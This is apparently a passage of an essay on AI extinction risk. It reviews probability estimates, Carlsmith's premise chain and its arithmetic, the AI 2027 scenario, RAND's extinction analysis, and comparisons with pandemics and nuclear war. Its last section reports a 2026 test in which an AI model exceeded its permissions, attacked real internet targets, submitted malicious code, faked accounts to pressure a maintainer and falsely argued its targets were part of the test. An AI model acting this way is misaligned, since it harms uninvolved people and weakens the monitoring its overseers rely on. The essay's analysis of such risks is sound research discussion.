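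Each path is a class of scenarios, and many sceptics want a more specific story. They say a clever machine would still need weapons, factories and helpers in a physical world where plans go wrong. When they find a weak step in a story, the person telling it replies that the argument never depended on the details. To the sceptics, this makes the claim seem impossible to refute.

### Probabilities without a method

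People who can't describe how an AI catastrophe would happen sometimes give a probability instead. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such a number carries no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They argue that forecasts of extinction from AI have no better support than this alien forecast.

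An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past cases resemble human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or whether people could control it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would give a very low probability of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current AI rather than the future technology people fear.

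A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a much larger one should come and what it would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anybody might produce.

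A forecaster's track record is little help with such small probabilities. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave an answer below 1%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show which was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone with an excellent record on elections could therefore overstate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell. People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

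This is a strong case against basing a law on anyone's percentage. It doesn't show that the danger is small, and much of it also applies to nuclear war. Experts who considered the same nuclear crisis gave estimates 20 orders of magnitude apart, yet few people would argue that this is a reason to close early-warning stations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, and want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The reader is right that the claim about restrictions needs its own argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor promised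 for a later essay.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts because they show who predicts AI progress well. That is true of forecasts about milestones such as test results, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to make, but nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction.

### Nielsen's three paradoxes

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) takes seriously the danger from AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, but thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. An AI investor had complained to him that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". Nielsen sympathises, and gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes, why such detail is hard to provide.

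The best proof that somebody could cheaply destroy the world would be a working recipe, and publishing it would create the danger. Nielsen therefore wants people to keep the details vague, which is what frustrates the investor. This is a good reason to withhold instructions for a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold an account of how people might lose control of AI. Many of the steps would be ordinary decisions by companies and governments, such as giving AI systems more work and checking it less, and describing those decisions doesn't help anyone build a weapon. As with secret warnings about biology, someone who has no argument can also claim to have one that is too dangerous to share.

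Another paradox is that a convincing warning can prevent the disaster it predicts by changing what people do. If a physicist in 1940 had shown that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one, and the prediction would never have come true. So the absence of a disaster doesn't prove the warning wrong. But anyone whose prediction has failed can say the same, so they should have to show what people did differently because of the warning. In one of Nielsen's examples, countries largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, a treaty they signed because of the warnings. In another, fears of a "population bomb" in the 1970s faded as people moved to cities, used birth control and grew more food, and much of that would probably have happened without any warning.

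For the same reason, Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", since the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. A useful estimate would have to state which precautions it assumes. Stating them is harder for AI than for climate change, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. A company can burn coal with no thought for the climate, but a company that sells AI has to make it do what customers want. Some work on control is therefore part of the product, and nobody can say what AI development without safety work would look like.

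The last paradox is that any route to extinction people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so they can't write out the plan of a mind much cleverer than their own. Some people who fear AI compare this to playing chess against a world champion, where a beginner can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but we are sure the beginner will lose because the champion has beaten thousands of people under fixed rules. No AI has a record of taking over countries, and as Nielsen notes, a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. If people can find a route that works, a cleverer system could also use it or find a better one. Because of the paradox, people can't be expected to predict the exact plan, but they still need a plausible example or a good reason to think that intelligence would bring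 that much power.

Nielsen says that these obstacles hinder both sides, whether the fears are well founded or "total baloney". Sceptics can't show that no recipe for destroying the world exists, and believers who had one couldn't safely publish it. Without decisive arguments, people tend to adopt the views of their friends. The paradoxes explain why the evidence is poor, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of the danger.

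Nielsen gets around the problem by dividing the question. The first part, put to an all-knowing oracle, is whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world. That is a question about physics and present technology, and it doesn't mention AI. If the answer might be yes, one can ask separately whether an AI could discover the method, whether its safeguards would stop it from telling anyone, and whether anyone would use it. In a later talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) takes a story about an attack by a doomsday cult through a series of objections, and says the story is meant to set out the arguments rather than to convince anyone. The objection Nielsen rates highest is that police, regulators and other institutions would stop the attack with AI's help. The two sides can then argue about whether institutions would adapt quickly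 enough, which is a narrower question than whether doom is likely.

### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case for loss of control as six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. He gave each a probability of holding by 2070:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
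| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to make such systems safe than to make ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They end up taking power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is:

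0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith held these numbers lightly. He gave a range from 0.1% to 40%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Critics thought that the method itself pushed the answer down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, also named the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gives 1 in 64, or about 2%, and Trump won. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of three errors behind such estimates:

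- People multiply the probability that each step has on its own, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Even people who know this rarely change their minds as much as they would if they had watched those steps happen.
- They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage.
- They favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely, and a determined sceptic can always lengthen the list.

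The first error can be large. Take three invented steps: AI systems defy their instructions, the safeguards miss it, and people fail to regain control. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each step has a 0.8 chance, and if it isn't, each has a 0.1 chance. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each the average, 0.45:

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.09, or 9%

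But if AI systems have already defied their instructions, AI is probably hard to control, and the safeguards are more likely to miss the problem. On these assumptions the second step has a conditional probability of 0.72, and the third, 0.79:

0.45 × 0.72 × 0.79 = 0.26, or 26%

The correct answer is nearly three times the naive one. Conditional probabilities can also lower the total. If the first act of defiance frightened people into much stricter controls, the later steps might have probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.3, and the total would be under 3%. Nielsen's point about strong warnings applies here, in the middle of the chain.

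Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of no second route with even a 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to pad the list of possible failures. He admitted to a version of the third error in his first attempt, where several entries for "other" failures added up to 75%. Kaufman still recommends the method because businesses use it successfully to predict how many people will get through each stage of a sale. That is good evidence for the arithmetic, but businesses can measure each stage on thousands of customers, and there is no comparable data for the end of the world.

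Skilled forecasters of world events also often break questions into steps, partly because people tend to overestimate the chance that a quarrel will become a war. Abandoning the practice would be a mistake. One critic argued that an estimator has only an 8% chance of getting through six steps without an underestimate, but reached that figure by the same method, multiplying six guesses that began with a 90% chance of not going too low on the first step and 80% on the second.

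Carlsmith formally avoided the first error by using conditional probabilities, though nobody can be sure he adjusted them far enough. He also considered routes to catastrophe in which one of his premises is false, such as a laboratory building a dangerous system out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to. He doubted that these routes made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

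### Adding up the routes

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at more than three in four. In 2022 he explained that he saw catastrophe as a disjunction, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. In his view, for things to go well, the state of the world has to allow a good outcome, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, and the organisation that has the AI has to use it well.

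Catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to hold, whereas survival requires all three of Soares's requirements to be met. If every item had an even chance, catastrophe would be 1.6% likely on Carlsmith's list and 87.5% likely on Soares's. This arithmetic doesn't show which list is better. Carlsmith and Soares mainly disagree about what would happen if nobody made an unusual effort, and whether safe AI is much harder to build than AI that merely looks safe. Someone who thinks ordinary commercial testing would produce safe systems will regard Soares's second requirement as easy to meet. If each requirement has a 90% chance of being met, the risk of catastrophe falls to 27%.

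People who add up routes can make the sceptic's mistake in reverse. Suppose someone lists 12 independent ways in which AI could destroy humanity and gives each a modest-sounding 10%:

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, or 72%

If the right figure for each were 1%, the total would be 11%. This error is harder to catch than the multiple-stage fallacy because people seldom write the numbers down. They say that there are many ways it could happen, and the listener inflates the probability. The routes are also unlikely to be independent, since one good method of controlling AI might block most of them.

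### What two detailed scenarios added

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", which gave the sceptics much of what they had asked for. It tells a story of the next few years in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and each generation builds a cleverer one. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and drones, to make room for solar panels and data centres.

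The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, according to *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian report by HotNews. In the same report, Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said that AI would need far more practical skill for such a scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

The story had dates, so people could check it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the authors judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. They had already moved their forecast for fully autonomous programming from 2027 to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

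The largest change came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. They all now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

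Marcus's description now fits the first half of the scenario badly. Murray's objection holds up better, because AI research happens mostly on computers, and rapid progress there is compatible with slow change in factories and hospitals. The authors' record is also a reason for some caution about their new dates. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, and they describe their explanations for the error as highly preliminary. The update is also almost entirely about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Whether such AI would turn on people, and whether it would win, is as open as it was when the scenario appeared, so roughly correct dates don't justify equal confidence about the drones.

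A RAND team turned the sceptics' demand into a hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove it using three familiar dangers. The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the lead researcher, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

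They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A pandemic was a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either. However, some industrial gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable if AI arranged their production without inspectors noticing.

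The team thinks none of this could happen by accident. AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the means to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

The exercise was more useful than another probability estimate because it identified ways to intervene against each danger, such as watching for outbreaks or restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases. Both would be worth doing even if AI never became dangerous. But the team examined three methods that people already knew about, so it could say little about the residual category, which would include any methods a superintelligence devised itself.

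Critics also objected that extinction was the wrong test, because a conqueror rarely has to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people in a country of about 9 million, and the Dutch army surrendered almost at once. An AI that had gained lasting control could pursue any other goal at its own pace. This is a good reason not to treat the RAND study as a verdict on loss of control, but the practical obstacles remain, since an AI that wanted to rule would too need physical power and human helpers.

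Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That judgement depends on how one weighs the benefits against the risk, which can't be determined from the team's scenarios.

### A lower bar for larger harms

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that much of this debate misplaces the burden of proof. The more disastrous a failure would be, he says, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm.

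Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice. The company's managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000, and engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the human species.

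The principle is sound as a rule about what deserves attention, but without some demand for evidence it would also apply to Pascal's mugger. Price guards against this by asking people to listen to experts, and some leading AI scientists do fear extinction. But the *Challenger* engineers could also name the part, explain why cold would make it fail, and recommend a simple remedy, waiting for warmer weather. Price acknowledges that their authority was unusually clear because they had designed the system. His figure of 1 in 10 million is also impractical as a condition for going ahead, since nobody has a method that could show that a risk from AI is that low.

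Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom because of a risk has to justify their estimate of it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Price is mainly asking people not to dismiss a danger, which requires little of them, while Narayanan and Kapoor are resisting policies that could be very burdensome. They do conflict over measures in between, such as limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to download, which would restrict developers who may pose no danger but whose absence would expose people to a risk they never agreed to.

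### Comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison lends credibility to the AI risk because governments already take the other two dangers seriously, but specialists have criticised the comparisons with both pandemics and nuclear war.

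Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, points out that a disease attacks bodies, which change little and are studied intensively. AI could do harm through computers, power grids, markets, courts or governments, few of which were built to withstand an attack. Public health also has reporting systems, laboratory standards and a treaty against biological weapons, while Manheim found almost nothing comparable for AI. Commenters replied that diseases can attack crops too, and that a comparison is only good or bad for a particular purpose. Manheim was willing to say that AI, like COVID-19, requires early action because it grows exponentially, but he objected to the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

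Most of these differences make AI look harder to defend against, so they don't help the sceptics. But they weaken the hope that general preparation will work as well for AI as it did for COVID-19. Vaccine designers could prepare for an unknown virus because it was likely to resemble known viruses in its family. Nobody has sorted the possible failures of superintelligent AI into families where studying one failure would reveal much about the others.

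*Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, because AI is already disrupting society through disinformation and polarisation, and the effects spread in complex and uncertain ways. That comparison fits a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one task after another until they can't take them back, but it fits a sudden takeover badly. Nuclear winter also has better evidence behind it than either AI scenario, since scientists can model smoke and sunlight, and the weapons that would start the fires exist.

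The nuclear comparison supports the idea that people can reasonably fear a disaster without knowing its exact course. But those who fear superintelligent AI are closer to the position of Szilard and Einstein in 1939, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, and the mechanism they fear is less well tested. Superintelligent AI does not exist yet, and the worst engineered diseases may not either. AI is easier to investigate, however, because a few companies are building increasingly capable systems and selling many of them, so outsiders can test one generation before the next arrives.

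### What AI systems have already done

Vermeer notes that by 2025 developers had seen AI systems capable of scheming and deception. A more serious case came in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a model from OpenAI took the other two.

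In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI (2026) found that the incident had caused no real-world harm but still called it serious, because people increasingly let AI models carry out long tasks unsupervised.

The institute then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often produced invalid arguments that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub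 project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The incident refutes the sceptical argument that AI systems deceive people and exceed their instructions only in stories. It also resembles the precursors that reviewers of Rasmussen's reactor study looked for. But it is weak evidence for the later steps. The model was pursuing the task it had been given, and nothing suggests that it sought power for its own sake. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A follower of Sagan would reply that the next model may be harder to catch, especially since Järviniemi and colleagues warn that false justifications could make monitoring more difficult.

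Carlsmith's premises give a rough idea of how much such evidence can change the total. The November forecasts bear on the first premise, that people can build highly capable systems. Raising it from 65% to 100% moves his original 5% to about 8%. Suppose that incidents like this one also convinced someone that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that only look safe, and that they raised the third premise from 40% to 100%, which is more than one incident could justify:

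1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.20, or 20%

The largest remaining uncertainty is the 40% chance that AI systems that seek power would succeed in taking it from nearly everyone. No test has measured this yet, and a sceptic could put it at 1% and a believer at 90% even if they agreed about everything else.
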